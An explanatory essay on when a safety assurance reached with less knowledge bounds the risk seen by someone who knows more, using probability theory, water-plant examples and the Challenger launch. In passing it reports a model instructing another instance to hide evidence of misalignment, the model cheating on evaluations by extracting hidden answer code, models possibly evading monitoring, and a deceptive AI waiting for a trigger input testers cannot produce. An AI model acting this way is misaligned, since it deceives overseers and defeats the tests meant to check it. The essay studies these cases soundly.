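# When a safety assurance reached with less knowledge should reassure those who know more

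## States of knowledge and safety assurances

A safety assurance is a conclusion that a system is safe, or that its risk is below a stated number. The person who gives it reasons from particular facts, calculations and concepts, which usually differ from those available to the person who receives it. Engineers, insurers and regulators have long dealt with this gap. It matters a great deal for artificial intelligence, because developers show outside assessors only part of what they know, and nobody can follow everything a large model computes. The difficult case is when someone who knows more than the assessor has to decide how much to rely on the assessor's conclusion that an AI system is safe.

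The evaluation group METR (2026) wrote in June that it did not believe OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development. Its staff had access to the model and its raw chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before it answers), along with benchmark scores and questionnaire answers from OpenAI. METR added that traditional evaluation before release cannot answer one important question, whether newer models are merely learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because answering it takes deep access to internal systems. An OpenAI engineer with that access who reads METR's assurance may well know more than METR did about the risk that worries her.

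The problem appears in a purer form in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The paper tries to define when a question-answering system is better informed than any simpler computation, including one that might be trying to trick it. Under its definition, someone has to make this comparison from their own standpoint, and the system must know every fact that belongs to that standpoint. Some of the schemes Christiano had in mind restrict what the humans inside them may read, which takes away some of their knowledge. One would then have to judge the scheme from an equally "impoverished" standpoint and hope that this was good enough. Christiano saw that this risks begging the question, since someone still has to judge whether it is good enough.

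A commenter objected that people should by default distrust a perspective less informed than their own, and that Christiano had given no reason to do otherwise. Christiano replied with an example. Suppose someone convinces you that you would expect good outcomes from an AI if you knew little chemistry. He thought you should be "pretty happy" with that, even though a chemist might foresee a disaster. He did not rely heavily on this argument, and said that needing such a lemma was a sign of a deficient definition. The disagreement is still substantive, and settling it requires some definitions.

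### Probability relative to a state of knowledge

A *state of knowledge* consists of the facts, computations and concepts that a reasoner uses to assign a probability. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that every probability of this kind is relative to some evidence. His *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955) explains such probabilities through betting. If a hypothesis has probability 3/5 on certain evidence, a person with that evidence and no other relevant knowledge would be unreasonable to bet on it at odds higher than 3 to 2.

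His illustration has one die and three observers. The first knows only that the die is a regular cube, and gives the ace a probability of 1/6. The second also knows that the die is heavily loaded, but not towards which face, and still gives the ace 1/6. The third knows that the load favours the ace, and gives it more than 1/6. The first two observers show that extra knowledge need not change a probability, and that two people can agree on a probability without knowing the same things.

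The *conditional probability* of a hypothesis given some evidence is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the evidence. Carnap worked this out for four balls, each black or white, which makes sixteen possible sequences. Suppose the first three balls are black, white, black. Two sequences remain, one with a black fourth ball and one with a white. Carnap's first method gives each of the sixteen sequences a starting probability of 1/16, so the probability that the fourth ball is black is 1/16 divided by 2/16, or 1/2. His second method gives the sequence ending in black a starting probability of 3/60 and the one ending in white 2/60, so the answer becomes 3/5. The probability before the evidence is the *prior* and the one after it is the *posterior*. People with the same evidence can therefore disagree if they began with different priors. Assuming that everyone starts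 from the same prior helps isolate the effect of knowledge.

In her lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the economist Annie Liang (2022) represents what a reasoner knows by dividing the possibilities into *cells*, sets whose members the reasoner cannot tell apart. Suppose there are six equally likely possibilities, and a reasoner has the cells {1,2,3}, {4,5} and {6}. If the truth is 2, he learns only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he gives the event "2 or 3" a probability of 2/3. A second reasoner has the same cells, except that {1,2,3} is split into {1,2} and {3}. Her state of knowledge is *finer*, and his is *coarser* because he has only part of her information. Her probability for "2 or 3" is 1/2 in the cell {1,2} and 1 in the cell {3}. His probability is the average of hers, weighted by the probability of each smaller cell within the larger one: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1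 = 2/3.

Often neither of two people has the finer state of knowledge. Liang's second reasoner has the cells {1,2}, {3,4}, {5} and {6}. She can tell 2 from 3, which the first reasoner cannot, but she can't tell 3 from 4, which he can. Outside assessors and developers are usually in this position, since METR has tested models from many companies and OpenAI has inside knowledge of its own. Assuming that one party knows strictly less is a simplification, but a useful one because it leaves the assessor no private facts to rely on.

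### A water plant with a shared power line

In an invented example of that simple case, an AI system runs the pumps of a town's water plant and switches to a backup pump when the main one stops. An assessor puts the probability of a serious failure this year at 0.001. The plant's operator knows everything the assessor used and also knows that the two pumps share a power line. A single fault on that line can stop both pumps, and then switching to the backup will not help.

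The assessor had considered the possibility that the line was shared and had given it a probability of 0.02. If the line is shared, the risk of serious failure is 0.04, and if it is not, the risk is about 0.0002. Counting outcomes across 100,000 imaginary plants that all match the assessor's file makes it easier to see how these figures fit together.

| Wiring | Plants | Serious failures in a year | Risk |
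|---|---|---|---|
| Shared power line | 2,000 | 80 | 0.04 |
| Separate power lines | 98,000 | 20 | about 0.0002 |
| All plants matching the file | 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 |

The assessor has made no mistake, since giving 0.001 to every plant in the table yields the right total number of failures. But four fifths of those failures happen in the 2% of plants that share a line, and the operator knows that hers is one of them, so her risk is forty times his figure. The lower the probability that the less informed person gave to the extra fact, here 0.02, the further the risk can rise above that person's estimate for someone who knows the fact.

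### Three ways to know less

This assessor knew the right question to ask about the wiring and gave each possible answer a sensible weight, but he did not know which answer was true.

Suppose instead that he has the complete wiring diagram but has not yet traced the page on which the two supply lines meet. His facts imply the shared line, but he has not worked that out. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this condition with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Someone who has calculated nothing can treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which gives an average of 4.5 per digit and an estimate of 90 for the sum. A proof that the first digit is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits bring it to 78.

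The sum was 78 all along, and no new information about the world arrived. Ordinary probability theory is poorly suited to this case. In Carnap's system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, logical truths get probability 1 whatever the evidence, so the system cannot represent a mathematician who is unsure of a digit. Cells do not help either, because the square root of 101 has the same sixth digit in every possible world, so there is nothing to split. Much ignorance about AI systems is of this kind. A developer can have every number that makes up a model and still not know what the model will do with a given input until somebody runs it.

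Or suppose the assessor treats the two pump failures as separate events and has never come across the idea that one cause can disable both. He lacks the concept of the *hazard*, meaning a condition of the system or its surroundings that can lead to serious harm. He never considered a shared line, so he did not assign the 0.02 probability to one. Liang points out that her model assumes every reasoner knows the full set of possibilities. She can enlarge the set when one reasoner is unsure what another knows, but only someone who already has the missing concept can do this. This third assessor might also arrive at 0.001, but for a plant in which the hazard does not exist.

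Each of these shortfalls needs its own treatment. Conditional probability can handle a missing fact, provided one also asks how the fact came to be missing. Unfinished computation needs a theory of estimates that improve as the computation proceeds. When the assessor lacks a concept, his beliefs contain no conditional probability that covers it, so one has to judge from outside those beliefs how likely he was to miss something.

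Christiano's chemistry example does not separate these kinds of ignorance. A person who knows little chemistry lacks facts about particular substances and cannot work out how they react. She may also not know that two harmless liquids can give off a poisonous gas when mixed. If she knows that unfamiliar reactions can be dangerous, her low estimate of risk already makes some allowance for them, and Christiano's "pretty happy" looks defensible. If she doesn't, her estimate makes no allowance for them, and the commenter has the stronger argument.

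### Why anyone would leave knowledge out

Some assessors know less because nobody told them more, while others deliberately set knowledge aside, most often because using all of it is too hard. Christiano expected that any proof of an AI system's good behaviour would have to start from less than people know, since nobody could write everything they know into a proof. A result that uses fewer facts also covers more cases. For example, an argument that doesn't rely on how one plant is wired also applies to plants that are wired differently.

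Withholding information from an examiner can also prevent bias, because she cannot favour a system if she does not know whose it is. It can limit manipulation too, since an AI system may produce some of the evidence about itself. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. An assessor who disregards whatever the system writes about its own safety gives up information but removes one way the system could mislead her.

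Confidentiality also gives readers of the same assurance different states of knowledge. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, while the public got a redacted one. In another report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to non-public material. In the original version of its review, published in May, it did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so the risk may still be low, but a reader with more information than the public did not accept the assurance as it stood.

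### The requirement of total evidence

A person deciding what to believe must base their probabilities on all the relevant evidence they have, including any that an assessor may leave out. Carnap called this the requirement of total evidence. He placed the rule in the methodology of induction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Inductive logic determines how probable a hypothesis is on any given evidence, and the rule specifies which evidence to use.

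Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts an example that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. Somebody draws a card from an ordinary pack and lays it face down, so the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then you notice a mark on the back, and you know that only 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Each probability is correct given its own evidence, but everyone would base a bet on the second. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why the second is better. I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision.

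METR followed something like the rule in its June evaluation. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR treated none of these estimates as robust and based its conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

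The philosopher Patrick Suppes had doubts about the requirement to use all the evidence. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (Suppes 1966) starts with a man, Jones, who has probability *r* of living another fifteen years given that he is between fifty and sixty, and a lower probability *s* given that he is between fifty-five and sixty-five. Both descriptions are true of him. The standard answer is that neither figure uses all the evidence, which puts Jones between fifty-five and sixty. Suppes replied that people forecast the weather and catch balls without listing their total evidence, and that statisticians often leave data out because using all of it is too unwieldy. He preferred to tie each probability to the evidence behind it, so that *r* and *s* no longer contradict each other. This removes the paradox, but it is less help to Jones's insurer, who needs the probability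 for a man between fifty-five and sixty and cannot get it from *r* and *s* alone.

Suppes also remarked that deductive logic has no such requirement. If the assessor had proved, from premises the operator accepts, that the two pumps can never stop together, no further fact could weaken the proof. Learning about the shared line could only show that a premise was false. But a probability can be exactly right given the evidence behind it and badly wrong for someone who knows one more fact.

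So the operator of the water plant must use 0.04, however carefully the assessor arrived at 0.001. His assurance *transfers* to her only if hearing it should make her more confident of safety than she was before. She already has every fact he used, so if she has also done every calculation he did, she learns nothing from his report. If he has done work that she has not, such as running the AI controller through thousands of simulated pressure drops, his verdict is evidence of how that work came out, and she should weigh it together with what she knows about the power line. She should not average 0.001 with her own figure as if it were a second opinion, because she already took into account everything that led him to 0.001 when she arrived at 0.04.

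## How far a coarse probability limits the finer one

The operator's 0.04 is forty times the assessor's 0.001, but both come from the same table of plants, and simple arithmetic connects them. Every plant in the table has either a shared power line or separate ones. The overall probability of a serious failure is therefore the sum of two parts, one for each kind of wiring:

0.02 × 0.04 + 0.98 × 0.0002 = 0.0008 + 0.000196, or about 0.001.

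The same holds for any number of cells. Write F for a serious failure and C₁, C₂ and so on for the cells of the finer state. P(F | C₁) is the risk for someone who knows that the truth lies in the first cell. Then

P(F) = P(C₁) × P(F | C₁) + P(C₂) × P(F | C₂) + …

because each term is the probability of a failure inside one cell, and every failure falls inside exactly one. Mathematicians call this the *law of total probability* or, when it concerns averages of any quantity, the law of iterated expectations. Every coarse probability is therefore a weighted average of the finer ones, as in the earlier example with six possibilities.

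Someone about to learn more should therefore expect her later probability to equal her current one on average. As Liang remarks, if she expected it to move in a particular direction, she should have moved it already. Christiano and colleagues want estimates that improve through calculation to behave the same way, but this is a requirement they propose rather than a theorem.

The average is a poor guide to the risk at any single plant. Tracing the wiring lowers the risk from 0.001 to 0.0002 in 98 plants out of 100 and raises it sharply in the other two. More extreme splits are possible. Liang proves that for any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, some source of information would produce it. For example, an alarm could sound at every plant that is going to fail this year and at about one in a thousand of the rest. Among 100,000 plants, it would sound at roughly 200, and half of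 those would fail. An operator who hears it faces even odds of failure, although the assessor's 0.001 was still correct.

### Before the extra facts arrive

The coarse risk is the average of the finer risks, weighted by the probability of each cell, so it limits how often the finer risk can be high. Let ε be the coarse risk, t a threshold, and p the total probability of the cells in which the finer risk is at least t. Those cells contribute at least p × t to the average, and the other cells cannot lower it. So p × t is at most ε, and p is at most ε/t, which is *Markov's inequality*.

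For the water plants, the chance that a fuller inspection will reveal a risk of 0.04 or more is at most 0.001/0.04, or 2.5%. The actual chance is 2%. For the alarm, the chance of learning that the risk is one half is at most 0.001/0.5, or 0.2%, and the actual chance is also 0.2%.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of cells, so the limit holds however thorough the inspection is. A regulator responsible for all 100,000 plants can rely on the fact that at most 2,500 operators could discover, even with complete information, that their risk is 4% or more. An operator who has already found the shared line can't use the limit, because it only restricts how many operators can be in her position.

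### Once the cell is known

For her there is a different limit. The probability of a failure inside her cell C cannot exceed the probability of a failure anywhere, which is ε. Dividing by P(C) gives

P(F | C) = P(F and C) / P(C) ≤ ε / P(C).

With ε = 0.001 and P(C) = 0.02, her risk is at most 5%. It would be 5% if all 100 failures in the table happened at the 2,000 plants with shared lines. Only 80 do, so her true risk is 4%.

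Statisticians meet this *cell bound* when they predict outcomes for individuals. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, say by 10 to 15 units. A method can give ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if it is right for more than 95% of older patients. If the doctor wants 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, the cell bound shows that 99.5% accuracy overall is enough, since 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. But this makes the ranges much wider and less useful.

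Barber and colleagues proved that if a method guarantees 95% accuracy for every group of that size, whatever the data look like, its ranges must on average be essentially no narrower than those from the crude approach. The proof assumes that the patients' characteristics vary continuously. The cell bound is therefore hard to tighten without some knowledge of where the errors fall.

Naming the groups in advance helps. Barber and colleagues also built a method that adjusts its ranges for a chosen collection of groups, and it works well if the collection is simple enough for the amount of data. The assessor of the water plant could similarly report one risk for shared lines and another for separate ones, but he could not report a risk for every combination of facts that some operator might know.

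An alternative is to measure the average risk in the worst group of a given size, as *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) does for machine-learning models. The evaluator chooses some attributes, estimates the risk for each combination of them, and averages the risk over, say, the worst 5% of the population. If the attribute is the plants' wiring, the worst 5% consists of the 2,000 shared-line plants and 3,000 others, and their average risk is 1.6%. The cell bound alone would allow an average of up to 2%.

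Li and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse, fixing the highest acceptable risk and finding the smallest group size at which even the riskiest group stays within it. If 1% is acceptable, that size is about 8.1% of the plants. Assessors would do well to publish this size, because the operator can then check whether her group is large enough for the assurance to cover. Her group makes up 2% of the plants, so it is too small.

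### What ten more facts do

Operators know many facts besides the wiring. Suppose an operator knows ten independent facts about her plant, each of which had even odds beforehand. Her cell then has probability 1/1,024, and the cell bound is 0.001 × 1,024, or 1.024. Since no probability exceeds 1, the assurance no longer guarantees her anything.

| Even-odds facts known | Share of plants matching all of them | Highest risk possible if ε is 0.001 | Highest risk possible if ε is 0.000001 |
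|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 3.2% | 0.0032% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | no limit | about 0.1% |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | no limit | no limit |

Each new fact of this kind doubles the bound, so making the assurance a thousand times stronger offsets only about ten more facts. Anyone who has run a plant for a week knows far more than twenty things about it.

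If ε is zero, the bound ε/P(C) is zero for every cell with positive probability, so finer knowledge cannot raise the risk. For any ε above zero, the risk is 1 in some conceivable state of knowledge, the one whose cell contains only the plants that fail. An operator who watches both pumps stop is close to that state.

A probability of zero is less reassuring than the formula suggests. The formula divides by the probability of each cell, so Liang assumes that every cell has positive probability. She also describes a reasoner who cannot tell possibility 1 from possibility 2, and who gives possibility 1 a probability of zero and possibilities 2 and 3 one half each. When the truth is 2, he is certain of it, although nothing he has observed rules out 1. An assessor can likewise reach zero by giving no weight to a hazard he has never checked for. His zero then holds in every cell he considers possible,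 but it gives no assurance to an operator who finds herself in a cell he did not consider possible.

### When the risk itself does not change

When the cell bound rises above 1, the operator loses a guarantee, but her risk may not have risen. Suppose the ten facts are irrelevant to the risk, such as the colour of the pump house and whether the manager's birthday falls in the first half of the year. Her risk is still 0.001, even though the bound is 1.024.

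Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes the difference precise:

P(F | C) = P(F) × P(C | F) / P(C).

The last fraction compares how common the operator's facts are among failing plants with how common they are among all plants. Shared lines occur in 80% of failing plants and 2% of all plants, so knowing that a plant has one multiplies the risk by 40. A given pump house colour is as common among failing plants as among all plants, so knowing it leaves the risk unchanged. The cell bound replaces P(C | F) with its highest possible value, 1, which treats every fact as though all failing plants shared it.

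The assurance carries over unchanged exactly when the extra facts are irrelevant to failure, given everything the assessor already used. If they are relevant, it may still support a weaker limit. For example, if engineers could show that a feature is at most three times as common among failing plants as among all plants, an operator who finds it would know that her plant's risk of failure is at most 0.003, however rare the feature is.

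Irrelevance here depends on what people know. A fact can matter physically and still leave the probability unchanged, as when Carnap's second observer learned that the die was loaded but not towards which face. Suppose the ten facts do affect the pumps, but nobody has any idea which of the 1,024 combinations are dangerous. Then no combination is more worrying than any other, and the operator's probability stays at 0.001. Markov's inequality still limits what she might find out later, since at most 102 of the equally likely combinations can turn out to carry a risk of 1% or more.

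Checking facts one at a time isn't enough to show that they're irrelevant. Imagine a different town where the builders connected each pump at random to power line A or B. The two pumps then share a line in half of such plants, and the risk averages about 0.02. Learning only that the main pump is on line A leaves the risk at 0.02, and so does learning only that the backup is on line A. Learning both raises it to 0.04. Li and colleagues found something similar in a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Looking at age and race together revealed large differences in the model's errors that looking at either alone did not.

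### From testing to use

So far the operator has learned more about a fixed set of plants. Often the circumstances change instead. Engineers test an AI system in one mix of situations, and customers use it in another. Let S(x) be the probability of situation x in testing, T(x) its probability in use, and r(x) the risk of failure in that situation. The risk in testing is the average of r weighted by S. If no situation is more than K times as likely in use as in testing, then

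risk in use = sum of T(x) × r(x) ≤ K × sum of S(x) × r(x) = Kε.

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) proves this for the error rate of a learned classifier. If the failure rate in testing is one in a million per request and K is 1,000, the rate in use is at most one in a thousand. A service that handles a thousand requests a day could then fail once a day on average.

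The cell bound is a special case. Learning that one is in cell C restricts the population to C and makes each possibility there 1/P(C) times as likely as before, so K is 1/P(C), which is 50 for the shared line.

The limit depends mainly on two assumptions. The risk in a given situation must be the same in testing and in use, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, and every situation that arises in use must have had some chance of arising in testing. Making one assumption easier to satisfy can make the other harder. If situations are described broadly, for example as "a request to write code", K may be small, but the requests under that heading may be more dangerous in use than in testing. With fully detailed descriptions, the risk in each situation stays the same, but many situations that arise in use will have had no chance of arising in testing, so no finite K exists.

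The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a case in which the second assumption fails badly. A deceptive AI system might behave well until it sees an input that it expects to meet in use but that testers cannot produce. For instance, it could pick a cryptographic puzzle that it thinks somebody will eventually solve, and wait for the solution. The testers' figure may be accurate for the inputs they can generate, but it puts no limit on how likely the system is to misbehave once it sees the solution.

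Even without an adversary, K is usually unknown. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* notes that much existing work assumes either a fixed ceiling on the ratio T(x)/S(x) or exact knowledge of it. In *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2024) tested ways to manage without either. They tuned prediction ranges on white wines and applied them to red ones, aiming to be right 90% of the time. Uncorrected ranges fell short, and ranges corrected with an estimated ratio also fell short because the estimate was imperfect. Guarding against every mix of wines within a set distance of the original made the ranges extremely wide. Keeping that distance limit and also assuming that the true ratio never falls where the estimated one rises produced ranges that reached 90% without being excessively wide.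 Here, rough knowledge of how use differs from testing helped much more than a worst-case guarantee that ignored it.

Designers can sometimes fix K themselves. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, a system that ranks the actions in human demonstrations by a stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the humans. If human actions cause on average one unit of unforeseen harm per million actions, a system that picks from the top thousandth causes on average at most one unit per thousand, provided that the stated goal leaves out only harms, not benefits. This limit does not hold for a system that may take actions no human took.

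The number is less firm in practice, because Carey had to train on recorded demonstrations alone, so the trained systems only approximated true quantilizers. They did better than full optimisers on all three simulated tasks. On two of the tasks, including the only one the guarantee covered, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the humans.

### The shared prior

Every inequality above uses one prior, shared by the assessor and the operator. They differ only in what they know, so they agree about how common and how dangerous shared lines are. Real assessors and operators may disagree about either.

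Suppose that, before looking at her wiring, the operator thought 30% of such plants had shared lines, while the assessor thought 2% did. Her coarse risk was then 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.0002, or about 0.012, so the assessor's 0.001 is not the average of her finer probabilities. By his estimate, the chance of discovering a risk of 4% or more was at most 2.5%, whereas by hers it was 30%. If she also thinks a shared line brings a 20% risk of failure, his figures no longer limit her risk to 5%.

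The coarse risk and the probability of the cell have to come from the same person, but it is easy to mix two people's priors by mistake. If an operator divides the assessor's published risk of 0.001 by her own 0.3 probability of a shared line, she gets a ceiling of about 0.33%, far below the 4% that both of them accept for a plant with a shared line. An assurance that consists of a single number includes only the coarse risk.

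If the operator and the assessor disagree only about how common shared lines are, the operator can treat the disagreement as a change of circumstances. She gives shared lines 15 times the probability that he does, so K is 15 and her coarse risk is at most 15 times his 0.001, or 0.015. Her 0.012 is within that limit. To work out K she needs the assessor's 2% as well as his 0.001.

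## Why it matters how the missing facts were chosen

The operator of the water plant learned about the shared power line by inspecting the wiring, and the same inspection would have shown her if the lines were separate. The averages and bounds so far assume that the possible findings divide the plants into cells that do not overlap, and that the plant's actual condition alone determines which finding she gets. Once somebody else decides which facts to pass on, the same plant can lead to different reports, and what she hears depends partly on that person's habits.

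Suppose the developer of her AI controller ran three hazard tests, A, B and C. She knows that exactly one failed, and each is equally likely to have failed. She cares most about A, which covers the switch to the backup pump, so she asks about it. The developer truthfully answers that B passed.

Once the developer publishes a pass from B, the odds between A and C depend on how it chose what to publish, so they may not be even. Suppose the developer knows all three results, always publishes exactly one pass, never publishes anything about A, and tosses a fair coin when B and C both passed. Suppose also that there are 300 such developers, and each test failed for 100 of them. Of the 100 for whom A failed, 50 publish the pass from B. All 100 for whom C failed publish B, because they never publish A. The 100 for whom B failed publish C. So 150 developers publish a pass from B, and A failed for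 50 of them. The probability that A failed is still 1/3, and the probability that C failed has risen to 2/3.

This has the same structure as the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host who knows where the car is opens a door that hides a goat, and the contestant must decide whether to switch doors. The operator has learned a good deal about C but nothing about A. The reason lies in the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of a report if the system is safe divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. B's pass is published half the time if A passed and half the time if A failed, so the ratio for A is 1 and the assurance does not transfer.

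The fair coin was an assumption. If the developer publishes B's pass with probability q when both B and C passed, the probability that A failed, given that publication, is q/(1 + q).

| How the pass from B came to be published | Probability that A failed | Probability that C failed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tosses a coin when B and C both passed | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Developer publishes B whenever B passed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
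| Developer publishes B only if C failed | 0 | 1 |
| Auditor drew B by lot and would have published a failure too | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The operator reads the same true sentence in every row. If she knows nothing about the developer's habits, she can only say that A's probability of failure is between 0 and 1/2. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for this situation, where the simple calculation is wrong and the selection mechanism is unknown.

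### When a report can be taken at face value

Crossing out B works when the report is equally probable under every possibility that it leaves open. A published pass from B leaves open that A failed or that C failed, so the condition is

P(B's pass is published | A failed) = P(B's pass is published | C failed).

With the fair coin, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1. When the auditor draws a test by lot, both sides are 1/3. Statisticians call this equality *coarsening at random*. Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, set it out for data that are rounded, cut off, partly categorised or missing. For estimating rates from such data, they also required that the quantities that govern the data be distinct from those that govern the coarsening. If careless developers build more hazards and leave more blanks in their reports, the number of blanks is evidence about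 the hazards, and an analyst who ignores it loses information.

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, asked how often the first condition holds. They distinguish a naive set of possibilities, here the three tests that might have failed, from a sophisticated set, which pairs each possibility with each report that might follow it. Conditioning on the report is always correct in the sophisticated set, and doing so in the naive set gives the same answer exactly when coarsening at random holds. Only non-overlapping reports guarantee that it holds whatever the probabilities. Cells never overlap, which is why the wiring inspection caused no problem.

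The simple calculation is much harder to justify when the possible reports overlap. The developer's two possible answers, a pass from B and a pass from C, overlap in the case where A failed. Grünwald and Halpern show that with two overlapping reports, both of which sometimes occur, the condition can hold for both only if the overlap has probability 0 or 1. So no way of choosing between B and C makes the simple calculation correct for both answers. If the developer always reports a pass from B when it can, for instance, the calculation is correct for that answer, but a pass from C means that B failed.

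Collecting more reports won't expose the problem either. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that, with finitely many possibilities, no pattern of reports can rule out coarsening at random. Suppose an auditor gathers a thousand replies from such developers, half naming B and half naming C. The replies would look the same if A never failed, and coarsening at random would then hold. But to accept that condition, the auditor would have to give up the belief that A fails a third of the time. So any argument for the condition has to come from knowledge of how people produced the reports.

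In medicine, this comes up whenever patients drop out of a drug trial. Researchers who assume that the drug would have worked equally well for the dropouts are assuming coarsening at random. Grünwald and Halpern mention a trial in which the physicians thought the effect on dropouts was very different. I think the honest fallback is to state how far the data might depart from this assumption and see how much the conclusion changes.

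A better course is to arrange the disclosure so that the condition holds. Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure that always achieves this, in which someone chooses a sensor by a rule that doesn't depend on the truth and then reports whatever the sensor shows. The auditor who picks a test at random follows this procedure. A regulator can get the same effect by requiring the developer to answer a fixed question about test A with "passed", "failed" or "not run", since those answers cannot overlap.

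### The flights left off the plot

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers held a three-hour teleconference about whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning, when the forecast was 31°F. Some of them worried that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the discussion from a 1989 paper on the shuttle's risk by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. A plot that played an important role in the discussion showed the joint temperature at launch and the number of damaged O-rings for the seven earlier flights with any such damage. The points formed a rough U, with damage at both the cold and the warm end, and the participants concluded that the flight record gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

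The plot left out the 16 flights without damage, all at 66°F or above, because people felt that they added no information about temperature. When those flights are included, all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. The question that evening was how likely damage was, which can't be estimated without the undamaged flights. The seven damaged flights can show only how bad the damage was at each temperature when it occurred.

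Using all 23 earlier flights, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated the probability of a catastrophic booster joint failure at 31°F to be at least 13%. For a launch postponed until 60°F, the figure was 2%. They calculated both figures after the accident, and they got the 13% by extending a fitted curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, so it is much less certain than the pattern in the flights themselves.

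How far the engineers were to blame is disputed. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* argues that they did not have the launch temperatures for all the flights, although they had tried to get them. It also argues that their case rested on physical evidence. On the 53°F flight, hot gas had blown past a seal and left thick black soot, while on a 75°F flight it left a smaller, light grey trace. If so, nobody hid the undamaged flights. The plot was just as misleading, however, because whether a flight appeared on it depended on whether it had been damaged. Selection needs no motive to do its harm. (Survival can select evidence too, as later arguments about particle colliders will show.)

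Facts were also filtered out between the engineers and the people who made the final decision to launch. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, those people did not know that the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers reversed that advice. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

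### What silence means

Developers have an interest in what people believe about them. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out what a sceptical audience should infer when an interested party says nothing.

Suppose each developer has measured its system's failure rate, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5%. It can publish the figure or withhold it, but it can't lie, and it wants customers to think the rate is as low as possible. If every developer withheld its figure, customers would assume the average, 3%, so developers with 1% or 2% would do better to publish. The average among the rest would then be 4%, so developers with 3% would publish too. That would leave only those with 4% and 5%, whose average is 4.5%, so developers with 4% would also publish. Only developers with 5% have no reason to publish, so customers should assume that any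 developer that withholds its figure has a failure rate of 5%.

The argument depends on every one of its assumptions, including that customers know the developer has the figure. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test, and customers cannot tell which. Then developers with rates of 4% and 5% can hide among those with nothing to report. By the same reasoning as before, customers should take silence to mean a rate of about 3.4%, which is worse than the 3% they began with but well below 5%, so a developer with 4% is now better off saying nothing.

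A developer may also have reasons not to publish that are unrelated to the result. A detailed account of how a system resists attack could help attackers, so a developer might withhold even a good figure. An outside reviewer who has read the unredacted version of a risk report, as METR did with Anthropic's report on sabotage, can say whether the missing passages weaken the argument.

The audience also has to notice the silence and wonder about it. Before each shuttle launch, managers held a review at which staff listed the problems still open. The Rogers Commission heard that in December 1985 Thiokol had asked for the O-ring erosion problem to be closed, although work on a solution was continuing. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January, five days before the launch, an entry in the tracking system marked the problem as closed. Two managers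 later testified that this was a mistake. Because the problem was listed as closed, nobody raised the O-rings as an open constraint at Challenger's review, and the managers there took the absence of a warning to mean that all was in order. Grossman and Milgrom's customers would have suspected the worst, but their reasoning would not have fitted this case either, because the silence came from an error in the records.

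A developer that publishes test results can still choose which ones to publish. Suppose a safe system always passes a test and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability of safety from 50% to 91%. But if the developer runs 20 independent versions of the test and publishes only one pass, an unsafe system will pass at least one version 88% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.14 and the probability of safety to 53%. The published result is identical in both cases, so a reader needs to know how many tests the developer ran.

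### Blurring the data on purpose

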